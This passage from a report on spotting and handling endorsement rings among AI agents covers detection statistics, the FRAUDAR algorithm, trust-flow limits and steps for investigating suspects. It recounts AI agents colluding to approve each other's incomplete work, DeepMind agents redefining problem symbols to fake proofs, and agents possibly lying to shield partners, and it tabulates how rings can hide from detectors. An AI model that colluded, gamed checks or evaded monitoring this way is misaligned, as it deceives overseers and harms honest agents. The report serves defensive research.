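If the log records each agent's model, an operator can compare the suspects with other pairs on the same model without collecting new data. The comparison pairs should also have similar instructions. However, agents with different declared models can still answer alike. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. An operator can check for hidden similarity by giving all agents the same test questions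 and calculating k for each pair.

To control for quality, the operator should compare verdicts on the same work, or on work that a trusted reviewer has judged equally good. The comparison should include agents that run on the suspects' model but have no ties to them, because they share the model's blind spots. The operator should also compare pieces of similar length. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, so a shared preference for long answers could be mistaken for a difference in quality.

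Hiding the author removes any favour that depends on knowing whose work it is. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) uses a related design, in which an agent sees the same wrong content from a peer inside or outside its own group. Neither method can distinguish an exchange of favours from favour for a label, because both kinds of favour depend on identity. A short test may also understate the effect, since *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) reports that distortions caused by identity built up over longer debates.

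Random assignment stops agents from choosing which of their partners' pieces to judge. If a high approval rate falls to normal under random assignment, the agents had probably been picking work they knew they would like. Random assignment doesn't remove shared taste from the judging, but it makes the other comparisons much more reliable because partners and strangers then judge comparable work. The order of the work should also be random, since reversing the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of the comparisons by Awuni and colleagues. Agents shouldn't be able to influence the draw by asking for particular work. In the simulation from *When Reviews Gate Access*, such bids cancelled the added protection that random assignment provides as a conference grows.

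The most direct way to test whether A favours B itself or B's style is to replace the partner. The operator gives A work from a newcomer that runs on B's model with B's instructions, but has its own name and no history with A. In a separate test, the operator moves B to a different model and keeps its name. If A favours the newcomer, the style or label explains it. If A keeps favouring B on the new model, their relationship explains it. Del Giudice and colleagues' mislabelled games are a similar test, but they studied families rather than individual partners, and votes rather than ratings of work.

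Early verdicts are the most informative after a replacement, because the newcomer could later start its own exchange with A. An operator that can copy A, including its memory, can run the test on the copy without replacing the real B.

### From 32 points to 17

Suppose the members of a suspected group all run on the same model and approve 92% of each other's work. Other pairs on that model approve 75% of each other's work, and pairs on different models approve 60%.

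The group's rate is 32 points higher than the rate for pairs on different models. Sharing a model accounts for 15 of those points, but not the other 17.

The choice of comparison also changes the strength of the statistical evidence. If the 92% comes from 46 approvals in 50 verdicts, the probability of at least 46 approvals is about four in ten million when the baseline approval rate is 60%, but about one in 500 when it is 75%. One in 500 is still strong evidence against a group named in advance, but not against one found by searching many groups. Both probabilities assume that verdicts are independent, which is doubtful for raters that run on the same model.

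Percentage points are a rough way to divide up the gap because rates can't go above 100%. Sharing a model doubles the odds, from 1.5 to 3, and belonging to the group nearly quadruples them, from 3 to 11.5. In log odds, sharing a model accounts for about a third of the gap rather than nearly half.

The operator then runs an experiment. It sends the suspects' work at random to partners and to strangers on the same model, and shows the author's name in half of the cases:

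| Raters | Author named | Author hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | 92% | 80% |
| Strangers on the same model | 80% | 79% |

Strangers approve 80% of the suspects' work, not the usual 75%, so five of the 17 points probably come from good work. Seeing the name raises approval by 12 points among partners and by one among strangers. The difference,

(92 − 80) − (80 − 79) = 11 points,

is the favour that depends on partners knowing whose work they are judging. If partners can recognise each other's work without a name, this figure is too low.

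With 200 verdicts in each of the four cells, 11 points would be about twice the standard error. That requires 400 verdicts between partners, which a group of five on the invented platform would take eight years to produce. The operator would have to give partners a much larger share of each other's work, or test copies of the agents instead.

Suppose the test uses copies of the agents and replaces B with a newcomer on the same model. If A approves 80% of the newcomer's work, A was favouring B in particular. If A approves 92%, it may favour every agent it recognises as a copy of itself.

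### Copies that favour each other without talking

In a hypothetical case, every copy of one model approves 92% of work labelled as another copy's, but only 80% of the same work without the label. The copies have never exchanged a message, many belong to different operators, and nobody has proposed a deal. Agents can also silently relax a rule in parallel without anyone proposing it, but here every copy benefits from the others' behavior.

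One view is that the operator should treat this as collusion. The copies' work gets ahead of better work, which harms the other agents just as much as if the copies had made an agreement. People need to communicate to collude because they can't be sure what their partners will do, but a copy can predict another copy's behaviour from its own. A rule that required evidence of messages would therefore exempt the agents that find coordination easiest. It would also reward anyone who fills a platform with copies of a model known to favour itself.

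The other view is that this is a bias in the model, like a preference for long answers. A ring requires an exchange, but the judges in the studies by Goel, Awuni and Ansari had nothing to gain from favouring related models. A penalty would mostly fall on operators who had chosen a popular model without knowing how it would rate others. Penalising agreement in general would be even worse, because more accurate models also make more similar mistakes.

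An experiment can show which view fits a particular model. The operator tells some copies that the author of a piece will never rate anyone, and tells the others nothing. If approval of labelled copies stays at 92% in both groups, the favouritism doesn't depend on getting anything back and is better described as bias. If approval falls to 80% in the group told that the author can't reciprocate, the copies are trading approval without exchanging messages, which meets the definition of a ring. The test requires the copies to believe what they were told, which the operator can check by asking them afterwards who could have rated them.

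The answer makes little difference to how the platform corrects the scores. Either way, it can hide the labels and have raters from several model families judge each piece. The mix of families matters. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the models it was judging reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. A platform whose agents nearly all run on one model can't form a balanced panel, so it would need people or outside models to find out how inflated its ratings are.

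## Detecting rings that hide and adapt

Most of the rings that researchers have injected into honest data did not try to hide. Agents who expect an investigation can change how they trade favours, although each change has a drawback for them.

| Way of hiding | Signal that weakens | Signal that remains | Cost to the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage (honest ratings of outsiders) | Share of a member's approvals that go to partners | Higher approval rate for partners than for outsiders | More work to judge |
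| Fewer favours | Approval rate inside the group | Approvals of partners' faulty work | Fewer undeserved approvals |
| Delayed favours | Timing | Approval rates before and after the first favour | Later rewards, and partners who may not pay back |
| Longer cycles | Reciprocity | Unusual verdicts on one partner's work | Fewer favours for each member |
| Changing membership | Totals for any fixed group | Shared operators, and each agent's verdicts on its partners at the time | New partners, any of whom may report the ring |

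Camouflage is the easiest of these to detect if the platform has recorded the opportunity set. When agents choose their own work, a ring member might approve all of its partners' work and 60% of everyone else's. If it judges four partners and eight outsiders a month, 45% of its approvals go to partners. Judging 24 outsiders instead would lower that share to 22%, but the gap between the two approval rates would remain.

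Doing fewer favours is harder to counter. Suppose members do a favour half of the time and otherwise judge honestly, so that they approve 80% of their partners' work. In a test of a named group, each verdict adds on average

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.09

to the logarithm of the odds that the group is colluding, compared with ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51 for members who always approve. The investigator therefore needs between five and six times as many verdicts. The ring gets half as many undeserved approvals a month, but nearly three times as many before the evidence is equally strong. Known faulty work is a better test. If a favour means a 90% chance of approving it and an honest rater has a 10% chance, these members approve it half of the time, so each approval still multiplies the odds of collusion by five.

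A ring gives up more favours by forming a cycle, because each of five agents can then favour only one partner instead of the four possible in a complete ring. On the invented platform with random assignment, the five links of a cycle produce about one verdict a month in total. A search must also consider 24 possible cycles for every group of five, which raises the number of consecutive approvals required from 37 to 43. Collecting them would take about three and a half years, compared with nine months for a complete ring. A platform is unlikely to find such a cycle from approvals alone, but the cycle produces only about 0.4 undeserved approvals a month.

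### How FRAUDAR scores a group

*FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) proves that camouflage can't lower a group's score if the score has a certain form. The method is designed to catch bought followers and fake reviews, so its graph has raters on one side and the things they rate on the other. An agent that both gives and receives endorsements appears once on each side.

The suspiciousness of a group S is

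g(S) = (sum of a over the entries in S + sum of c over the endorsements inside S)/(number of entries in S).

Here a is any prior suspicion about an entry, such as a shared payment card, and can be zero. The weight of an endorsement is

c = 1/ln(d + 5),

where d is the number of endorsements the target has received from everyone. An endorsement of a target with three endorsements counts 0.48, and one of a target with 100 counts 0.21. Popular targets count for less because many honest raters endorse them anyway. The weight falls slowly for a reason. With a weight of 1/d, a target with a single endorsement would contribute as much in total as a target with a thousand, and the search would return isolated endorsements instead of dense groups.

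FRAUDAR then peels the graph, as the densest-subgraph method does, each time removing the entry that contributes least to the total suspicion. Hooi and colleagues prove that the group it returns has at least half the highest possible score.

In this invented example, all values of a are zero:

```
ring               A, B, C and D all approve each other       12 approvals
popular agents     E, F, G, H, I and J each approve P and Q   12 approvals
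```

Both groups have eight entries: the ring has four raters and four targets, while the other has six raters and two targets. Counting approvals per entry gives 12/8 = 1.5 for each, so it can't tell them apart. With FRAUDAR's weights, the ring scores 12 × 0.481/8 = 0.72 and the popular agents' group scores 12 × 0.417/8 = 0.63. Peeling goes like this:

| Entries left | Number | Total weight | Score |
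|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 16 | 10.78 | 0.67 |
| Without E, F and G | 13 | 8.27 | 0.64 |
| Without H and I as well | 11 | 6.60 | 0.60 |
| Only the ring | 8 | 5.77 | **0.72** |
| The ring without one entry | 7 | 4.33 | 0.62 |

Now suppose that A, B, C and D each approve P and Q as camouflage. The ring's score depends only on the approvals inside the group and on how many approvals each member has received. Approving outsiders changes neither, so the score stays at 0.72. If the weight depended instead on how many approvals the rater had given, members could lower the score by approving many outsiders.

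The guarantee covers the ring's score but not the group that FRAUDAR returns. In the example, peeling now returns a group containing the ring, P and Q, with a score of 0.87. P and Q have only received approvals, so an operator looking for endorsement rings should check which agents in the returned group appear as both raters and targets.

Hooi and colleagues tested FRAUDAR by adding 200 fake reviewers and 200 products to Amazon data. Its F1 score was above 0.95 with and without camouflage, as long as at least 4% of the possible fake reviews were present. They also ran it on 1.47 billion real Twitter follows, where it found 4,031 accounts following 4,313 others, with 68% of the possible links present. In a blind check of samples, 57% of the followers looked fraudulent or had been deleted or suspended, compared with 12% of randomly chosen accounts.

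### When honest agents also endorse the ring

The proof assumes that camouflage doesn't change how many endorsements the ring's members receive. *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018) calls this case "active camouflage" and uses "passive camouflage" for links that honest users add to fraudulent targets. Members of an endorsement ring get passive camouflage without trying, because they also do real work that honest raters approve.

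In the example, if seven outsiders approve each member's work, the weight of the ring's own approvals falls to 1/ln(15) ≈ 0.37. The ring's score falls from 0.72 to 0.55, below the popular agents' group score of 0.63.

Hooi and colleagues have a weaker guarantee for this case. Suppose that at least a share λ of each target's endorsements is fraudulent. A group with m raters and n targets can then escape detection only if it has at most

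2(m + n) × g* × ln(m/λ + 5)

endorsements, where g* is the score of the group FRAUDAR returned. On the invented platform, about 11% of the approvals that ring members receive come from partners. Even if all 20 possible approvals within the ring of five were present, the formula would guarantee detection only if g* were below about 0.25. One month of honest approvals across the whole platform scores about 1.44, so the guarantee says nothing about a ring this small.

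Honest endorsements do much less to hide large groups. In another test on the Amazon data, Hooi and colleagues added honest reviews of the fraudulent products at half the density of the fake ones, and FRAUDAR's accuracy hardly changed. The fake reviews from 200 reviewers working together still formed a dense block. Spreading the fake reviews over more accounts weakens this signal, which *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) identifies as a weakness of FRAUDAR. In a small ring, the number of members limits how dense the approvals can become, which fits FRAUDAR's poor results on conference bids.

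### Training a detector against an opponent

A guarantee against camouflage doesn't cover agents that change tactics after learning which detector a platform uses. Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, treated this as a game between a spammer and a detector on three sets of Yelp reviews. They gave the spammer five strategies and the platform five detectors, including FRAUDAR, and estimated the revenue a target gained from undetected fake reviews.

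No single detector worked against every strategy. On one dataset, FRAUDAR limited one strategy's gain to 1.42 but left two others at about 4.90. Against the four strategies that used established accounts, the other detectors never reduced the gain below 4.89. Most detectors could catch 80% of the fake reviews without reducing the gain much, because they caught reviews from new accounts and missed the more influential ones. A ring detector could fail in the same way by catching many minor favours and missing the few that decide who wins.

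Dou and colleagues trained a weighted combination of the five detectors by repeating these steps for 50 rounds:

1. The simulated spammer picks strategies according to their current weights and posts fake reviews.
2. The platform adds up the detectors' weighted scores and removes the most suspicious 1% of reviews.
3. Strategies that produced a large gain get more weight in the next round.
4. The platform changes the detectors' weights to reduce the gain from the reviews it missed.

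The aim is to find weights that minimise the spammer's largest possible gain rather than its gain from one known strategy. With new accounts, the trained combination left the spammer with a smaller average gain than any single detector did on two of the three datasets. FRAUDAR did better on the third, where the test accounts had posted more reviews than the training accounts. The combination is trained only against mixtures of the five strategies, and a real spammer may use a different one.

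Recent work adapts to changing data without necessarily simulating an opponent. *CAMERA* (2026) detects fraudulent accounts that disguise their text, and learns from unlabelled data which text and graph clues are most informative. It outperformed earlier methods on nearly every measure across its datasets. Methods that assume one fixed kind of disguise did well on Reddit data but poorly on Instagram data. CAMERA can change which clues it relies on, which is different from training against a ring that studies its decisions and responds.

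Changing how the platform assigns work doesn't stop rings from adapting either, since Hsieh and colleagues showed in 2025 that assignment by text similarity can also be manipulated.

### What to keep secret

Keeping the detector secret makes it harder to evade, but secrecy may not last. Dou and colleagues note that only a few signals are useful for detection, so a spammer can keep trying variations until one works. An operator who can create AI agents cheaply can run many such trials and learn something about the detector from each flag or penalty. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) compares reputation systems that depend on secret algorithms to cryptography before it had formal proofs of security.

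A platform can publish its methods and keep only its random choices secret. Suppose four agents can trade favours as a complete ring, which gives them 12 favours a month, or as a cycle, which gives them four. The operator has time to investigate one pattern a month, and cancels all the favours if it picks the right one:

| Operator investigates | Gain from a complete ring | Gain from a cycle |
|---|---|---|
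| Mutual pairs | 0 | 4 |
| Cycles | 12 | 0 |

An operator who always investigates mutual pairs loses 4 favours a month to a cycle, and one who always investigates cycles loses 12 to a complete ring. If the operator investigates mutual pairs with probability 3/4 and cycles with probability 1/4, a complete ring gains an average of 12 × 1/4 = 3 favours a month and a cycle gains 4 × 3/4 = 3. Even agents who know these probabilities can't expect to gain more than 3.

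Running both checks every month is better than choosing one at random, and software can usually do it. Random choice is more useful when each check takes a lot of effort, as re-reading work does. It also matters that agents can't recognise a check, which is hard to ensure with gold items. If the platform keeps its records, it can later check an old month for the pattern it didn't check for at the time, so agents can't assume they are safe after a month without a penalty.

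### Putting a limit on borrowed trust

Some rings will escape any of these detectors, so a platform may also want to limit what they can gain. Trust-flow scoring does this by having trust flow through endorsements, starting from agents the operator already trusts. Each endorsement can carry only a limited amount of trust, and an agent's score is the most that can reach it across all routes combined.

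In this example, T belongs to the operator, H1 and H2 are honest, and A, B and C are a ring:

```
T → H1   30        H1 → A   5
T → H2   20        H2 → B   3

A ⇄ B,  A ⇄ C,  B ⇄ C       1,000 in each direction
```

Without the arrows inside the ring, A would score 5, B would score 3 and C would score zero. With them, all three score 8, because each can receive flow through both honest agents. Endorsing each other therefore raises their scores, but none can exceed 8, because any flow to the ring has to cross the arrows from H1 to A and from H2 to B, which together form a cut with a capacity of 5 + 3 = 8. Raising the ring's internal capacities from 1,000 to a million would not change these scores.

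A 2005 result by Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman explains why the starting point T matters. A reputation function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so that renaming the agents doesn't change the scores. Approval counts and average ratings are both symmetric. Traupman summarises the result as showing that any symmetric system is open to attack by Sybil identities. An attacker can copy the entire honest network with fake accounts. One of the copies then has the same position as the most respected honest agent, so a symmetric function has to give it the same score. Trust-flow scoring avoids this because it measures everything from T itself, not from an attacker's copy of T.

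Limiting each account's score doesn't limit the ring's total gain. If the ring creates 1,000 accounts behind the same cut, each can score 8, for a total of 8,000. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) make this criticism of maximum-flow scores in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. They propose dividing an attacker's total gain across all its accounts by its honest contribution, and requiring that this ratio stay finite however many accounts it adds. A platform would fail this test if it paid a bonus to every account with a score of 8, but would pass if it made the accounts share the 8 units.

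*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* also limits total damage, using the example of players who can do each other favours but can rarely tell when someone has done one. In Christiano's protocol, the worst-case damage per malicious user doesn't depend on the number of users, and it grows more slowly than the average number of interactions per user.

### AgentValve's bound

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues presented in October 2026, makes accounts share capacity when AI agents pay each other for services. A buyer can pay a seller only if routes between them have enough free capacity. The payment then reserves that capacity, so no other payment can use it at the same time. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

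- **Positive:** the capacity becomes free again, and the buyer's direct trust in the seller grows by the amount paid.
- **Neutral, or none before the deadline:** the capacity becomes free again and nothing else changes.
- **Negative:** the reserved capacity is gone for good.

If H is the set of honest agents and A is the set of dishonest ones, the guarantee is

F(t) ≤ C(t),

where F(t) is the most that honest agents could lose at time t on unsettled payments and on further payments the system would allow, and C(t) is the total capacity of the arrows from H to A. In the example with T, that limit is 8 for the whole ring, whether it has three accounts or 1,003. Zhang and colleagues tested up to 10,000 Sybil identities. Two simpler rules, based on total positive feedback, allowed a potential loss that grew in proportion to the number of identities, while AgentValve's stayed the same.

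The proof assumes that the agents where trust starts are honest, that other honest agents follow the protocol and settle their payments before the deadline, and that nobody can compromise the blockchain. A new seller can buy initial trust for a non-refundable fee of the same amount, so creating more accounts doesn't provide free capacity.

The bound applies to a single moment. If A sells H1 three good services for 4 each and gets positive feedback, H1's trust in A rises from 5 to 17, and the cut's capacity rises from 8 to 20. A ring that behaves well for a while can therefore put more money at risk later. Losses can also repeat, because the capacity becomes free again if buyers fail to notice faulty work before the deadline. Ten rounds of faulty work worth 8 each would cost them 80. This is a serious weakness for AI buyers that approve work without checking it, because their positive feedback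 would also raise the capacity.

Limiting trust also blocks honest trade. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 accounts from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments between connected accounts. The network lacked the capacity for 44 of them, whatever route they took. Even with the most generous limits tested, AgentValve allowed only 50 of the 100. In a denser synthetic network of 8,192 agents, the same limits allowed all 100, so AgentValve should block fewer honest payments as agents build trust in each other.

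## From a flag to a decision

Colluders are usually rare, so even a detector that seldom flags honest agents can be wrong in most of its flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents collude, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 1% of the honest agents. It flags 16 colluders and about ten honest agents, so about 62% of its flags are right. If it instead flags 5% of the honest agents, it flags 49 of them, and only about 25% of its flags are right.

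The odds that a random agent is colluding are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by the ratio of recall to the false positive rate. That ratio is 80 in the better case and 16 in the worse one. For 95% of flags to be right, the odds after a flag must be 19 to 1, so the ratio must be 19 × 49 = 931. A detector with 80% recall could then flag only about one in 1,160 honest agents.

Running the detector every month makes this worse. If false alarms are independent from month to month, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about 111 of the 980 honest agents at least once in a year. It will almost certainly flag all 20 colluders too, but they will make up only 15% of the flagged agents.

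How sure an operator needs to be depends on the response. Let B be the harm that a response prevents if the agent is colluding, and C the harm that it does if the agent is honest. With a probability of collusion p, the response is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, or

p > C/(B + C).

If closing an honest agent's account does nine times as much harm as leaving a colluder alone, the operator needs to be more than 90% sure that an agent is colluding before closing its account. If giving less weight to a few of an honest agent's ratings does a tenth as much harm as doing the same to a colluder prevents, about 9% is enough. A flag that is right a quarter of the time therefore justifies giving the ratings less weight but not closing the account.

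### Signals that share a cause

Flags from two different detectors can be strong evidence of collusion if the detectors' errors are unrelated. If each detector catches 80% of colluders and flags 5% of honest agents, each flag multiplies the odds of collusion by 80/5 = 16, and two flags multiply them by 256. If 2% of agents collude, an agent flagged by both detectors has about an 84% probability of being a colluder.

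But suppose one detector measures reciprocity, the other measures similar wording, and both tend to flag agents that share a model. Of the agents that the reciprocity test has flagged, the wording test flags 90% of the colluders and 60% of the honest ones. The second flag then multiplies the odds of collusion by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which brings the probability to 33%.

An operator can estimate the 60% from honest groups that resemble the suspects. The 90% is harder to estimate because the operator usually has to measure it on injected rings.

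Another approach is to add the signals into one score and compare the suspects' score with those of many similar groups. The resulting p-value allows for the signals' tendency to rise together, as long as the comparison groups share the suspects' models and type of work. Shuffled ratings aren't enough, because shuffling removes the agreement between agents that share a model.

If the operator has only separate p-values, it can multiply the smallest by the number of tests. For p-values of 0.004, 0.01 and 0.03, this gives 0.012, which is valid no matter how the tests are related. Fisher's method, which is based on the product of the p-values, gives 0.00013 but assumes that the tests are independent.

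Reciprocity, edge density and donor scores all rise when the same five agents approve each other, so flags on all three are only slightly stronger evidence than a flag on one. A payment record or a planted item adds more because it doesn't come from those approvals. Even a payment record isn't fully independent evidence, since agents that share an operator often run on the same model.

### What each level of evidence justifies

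| Level | What the operator knows | What it can reasonably do |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | A detector has singled out a candidate group | Save the records and collect new ratings |
| Unexplained pattern | The pattern persists in new ratings and exceeds that of similar honest groups | Discount ratings within the group and assign its members less of each other's work |
| Supported suspicion | Evidence from outside the ratings, or a targeted test, also points to collusion | Open an investigation and inform the agents' operators |
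| Finding | The approvals ignored quality and depended on a return, and the operators' answers don't explain this | Apply sanctions |

A finding needs evidence for both parts of the definition of a ring. Planted faults can show that an agent ignores quality when it judges a partner, but not that it does so in return for approval. That requires further evidence, such as a message about the exchange, or a test in which the agent stops favouring the partner once the partner can no longer repay it.

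If only the first part is established, the operator can still bar the agent from rating, on the grounds that its ratings are inaccurate. The operator doesn't have to claim that the agent made a deal, and this is also the right response to a careless rater.

### Running an investigation

1. Copy the ratings, assignments, messages and private notes, along with the agents themselves and their memories. Do this before contacting anyone or resetting anything.
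2. Use the opportunity set to compare the suspects with similar pairs, preferably on ratings that played no part in the flag.
3. Have someone read the messages and notes of the suspects and of some comparison agents without knowing which are which. Ordinary coordination can look sinister to a reader who expects a conspiracy.
4. Send partners' faulty work to copies of the suspects, with equally faulty work by strangers as a control. Decide beforehand how many items to send and what result would count against the suspects.
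5. Show the operators the evidence and give them time to answer. They may know about a shared specialism, a recent model update or a change of ownership.
6. Let someone who didn't build the case decide it.

The targeted test can settle a case quickly. Suppose a flag has a 25% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 3. Assume, as before, that colluders approve a partner's planted fault 90% of the time and honest raters 10%. If the suspect approves two different kinds of planted fault from the partner but rejects similar faults from strangers, the odds of collusion rise to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

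Asking the agents factual questions can also help. In an exploratory test with GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono had an auditor ask each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and told the agent that its partner would lose ten points if it answered "no". Colluding agents had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without the log, yet none of their 60 answers falsely claimed that it had arrived. Agents might, however, lie when an honest answer could get the partner shut down, as the peer-preservation research reported by Fortune suggests.

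### Reports from other agents

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a case study in which AI agents reported cheating by other agents without being told to. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) explains that 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems, and software checked their proofs. The agents had solved 37 problems when one found that it could redefine the symbols in a problem to make it trivial to prove. Accepted proofs went into a shared library, where other agents learned the trick, and within about 27 minutes they had "solved" the remaining 34.

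About 9% of the agents exploited the flaw, and another 5% did so after initially following the rules. Another 24% objected, and 62% never noticed.

Some of the reports would have been excellent leads. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent wrote a test file that confirmed the flaw, warned the others on a public board, and filed a bug report naming the method. Anyone could have checked its claim by running the file.

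However, the reports did not stop any of the cheating, because nobody read the complaints channel during the run and the agents could not remove false proofs or penalise the cheats. A platform that invites reports needs someone to read them in time to act on them.

In the same study, the fraudulent proofs were in a library that every agent could read, and most agents still missed them, which suggests that a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a group is honest. Reporting a problem also does not show that the reporter is innocent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the paper as saying that some agents that had joined in the cheating also submitted technical reports about the flaw. The 24 objections amount to fewer than 24 independent judgements, because all the agents ran on one model and many had seen the same files.

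An endorsement ring is harder to report than a broken proof checker because approving weak work can look like a difference of opinion. A ring could also file complaints against its rivals. A report is still valuable because it names suspects, and a named group is much easier to test than an unknown one, as long as the operator tests it on ratings the reporter hadn't seen.

### Responses that accuse nobody

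Some measures apply to everyone, so an operator can use them without deciding who is guilty. In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) let conference organisers limit the probability of assigning each reviewer to each paper. Their algorithm finds the probabilities that give the best expected match within those limits, then uses them to draw a random assignment that keeps everyone's workload within bounds. Whatever a reviewer bids, the chance of getting a partner's paper can't exceed the limit.

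The drawback is that the best-matched reviewers don't always get the paper. Suppose a paper needs three reviewers, its three best candidates each have a match score of 0.9, and the next three have 0.7. With a 50% limit, each of the six gets the paper half of the time, and the average score falls from 0.9 to 0.8. On data reconstructed from the 2018 ICLR conference, a 50% limit kept 90.8% of the best possible total score. The score measures how well reviewers' expertise and interests fit the papers, and the accuracy of their reviews could fall by a larger or smaller percentage.

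Organisers can set a stricter limit for particular pairs, such as past collaborators. The algorithm can also keep two reviewers from the same institution off the same paper. A platform could treat a candidate group like an institution, so that two members never judge the same work and outvote an honest rater.

*Making Paper Reviewing Robust to Bid Manipulation Attacks* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) instead reduces the weight of individual bids. The researchers simulated reviewers who bid as strongly as possible on one paper and on nothing else. Under a scoring system that the NeurIPS conference used in 2014, even the worst-matched reviewers then had a 40% chance of getting the paper. The proposed system trains a model on everyone's bids to predict which papers suit each reviewer, and assigns papers from those predictions. Under this system, bidding on only one paper lowered a reviewer's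 chance of getting it, because the model had less evidence of the reviewer's interests.

To counter colluding groups, the system also recalculates a reviewer's predicted score for a paper without the reviewer's own bids and the bids of the few others who raised that score most. If the reviewer is no longer among the top candidates, the system rules out the assignment, so an honest reviewer with a new interest could lose a paper. The defence also doesn't stop partners who would have been top candidates without cheating, and the public posts described earlier suggest that real partners often work in the same field. Wu and colleagues report that assignment quality was comparable to that of existing systems, but they measured it on synthetic bids.

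The AAAI conference took a simpler approach in 2021 and banned two people from reviewing each other's papers. This stops a pair from swapping reviews at one conference, but not across two conferences. Larger rings can also avoid the ban by reviewing in a cycle, where each member reviews the next member's paper.

On the invented platform with 60 agents, even a permanent ban on reciprocal rating would leave a ring of five with as many favours as before. The ban would remove half of the 20 ordered pairs inside the ring, but the platform would still need 720 verdicts a month, so it would use each remaining pair twice as often. The ring would still exchange about four verdicts a month, though its members would have to rely on partners they couldn't repay directly. The ban would also cause problems in small specialisms. If only two agents can check Finnish contracts, one of them would have no qualified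 rater.

Discounting ratings within a candidate group does less harm. On the invented platform, a ring member receives about 12 verdicts a month, and only about 0.8 of them come from partners. Ignoring those removes the ring's advantage and raises the random error in a member's monthly approval rate only from about 14.1 to 14.6 percentage points. If agents choose their own work and a member gets four of its 12 verdicts from partners, ignoring those four raises the error to 17.3 points. An honest group would get less precise scores, and specialists with no other raters could lose their scores.

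Suspending the same five agents would remove 60 verdicts a month from the platform. About 56 of those are honest judgements of outsiders' work, and fewer than two are the ring's undeserved approvals. Sanctions are still necessary for deterrence, because a ring that loses only its false approvals risks nothing by trying. The Indian Express reports that the DeepMind paper recommends graduated sanctions. On a rating platform, these could start with a warning and a temporary ban on rating, with account closure only after repeated findings.

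### What happened when Cahyono removed the offender

Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion*, a preprint from October 2026, tests whether such responses change how AI agents behave. It uses the game in which two agents accept each other's work without the required log because the reward favours acceptance. These pairs weren't clearly trading approval, so the results apply only indirectly to endorsement rings.

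Each pair played with the reward until both agents had accepted in two episodes. Cahyono saved the pair's history at that point and restarted it many times, changing one thing each time, so that he could compare each pair with itself. He did this for 15 pairs from each of three models, in 1,325 runs. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next four or five episodes:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
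|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Ten-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Ten-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
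| Past messages deleted, no reward | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private notes deleted, no reward | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| All memory wiped, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stopping the reward had little effect on two of the models. GPT-6-Luna's rate fell when Cahyono told the agents about the change, but in only eight of the 15 pairs, which could be chance. When Cahyono took histories from before the first joint acceptance, which were mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow summaries, nearly all the agents accepted at once, so they weren't just repeating themselves.

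The penalty was large enough to make acceptance a losing choice. If a partner's work is right with probability p, accepting earns 10p − 10 points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), which is higher whenever p is below 1. Yet the penalty alone had no clear effect on any model, though it lasted only four episodes and the agents might have needed longer to learn from it. A message naming the violation worked much better on GPT-6-Luna, lowering the rate in all 15 pairs.

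When there was no reward and one agent was replaced, the old agent still accepted in most of its verdicts. Replacement seems to solve the problem in this case only because the newcomer always refused. Telling GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner made no difference.

While the reward remained in place, newcomers learned to accept too. Within five episodes, pairs with one old agent had accepted jointly at least twice in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with two of 15 runs when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and four of 15. New DeepSeek pairs always accepted jointly at least twice, so an old agent couldn't make it more likely. When the newcomer came from a different model, pairs still did so in 69 of 90 runs.

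Wiping all memory ended the collusion, but deleting part of it often didn't. In a small test with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, agents that remembered only their last two episodes stopped colluding immediately. Those that remembered five stopped gradually, as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. A wipe doesn't remove the incentive, so while the reward continued, even pairs of new agents began accepting again, and DeepSeek pairs did so nearly as often as before.

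The most effective fix was to repair the channel so that complete logs could get through. The colluding agents then rejected nearly all the faulty work that Cahyono planted.

Removing one offender may leave the behaviour in place. A ring of five that loses one member still has 12 of its 20 ordered pairs of rater and rated agent. After closing an account, an operator should test the agents that worked with it and find out what made their behaviour worthwhile.

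The behaviour may be harder to stop in some tasks than in others. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna pairs that searched databases instead of checking code, joint acceptances nearly ended when the agents were told that the reward had stopped. Cahyono also studied only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, and pairs that take longer to start colluding might stop more easily.

### Training agents to keep the rule

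Luo and colleagues changed the agents instead. Their method, PROVE, appeared as a preprint in November 2026 and uses the same two-agent game. During training, the score for a verdict depends on whether the evidence arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, verdict right | +1 | +1 |
| Complete log received, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
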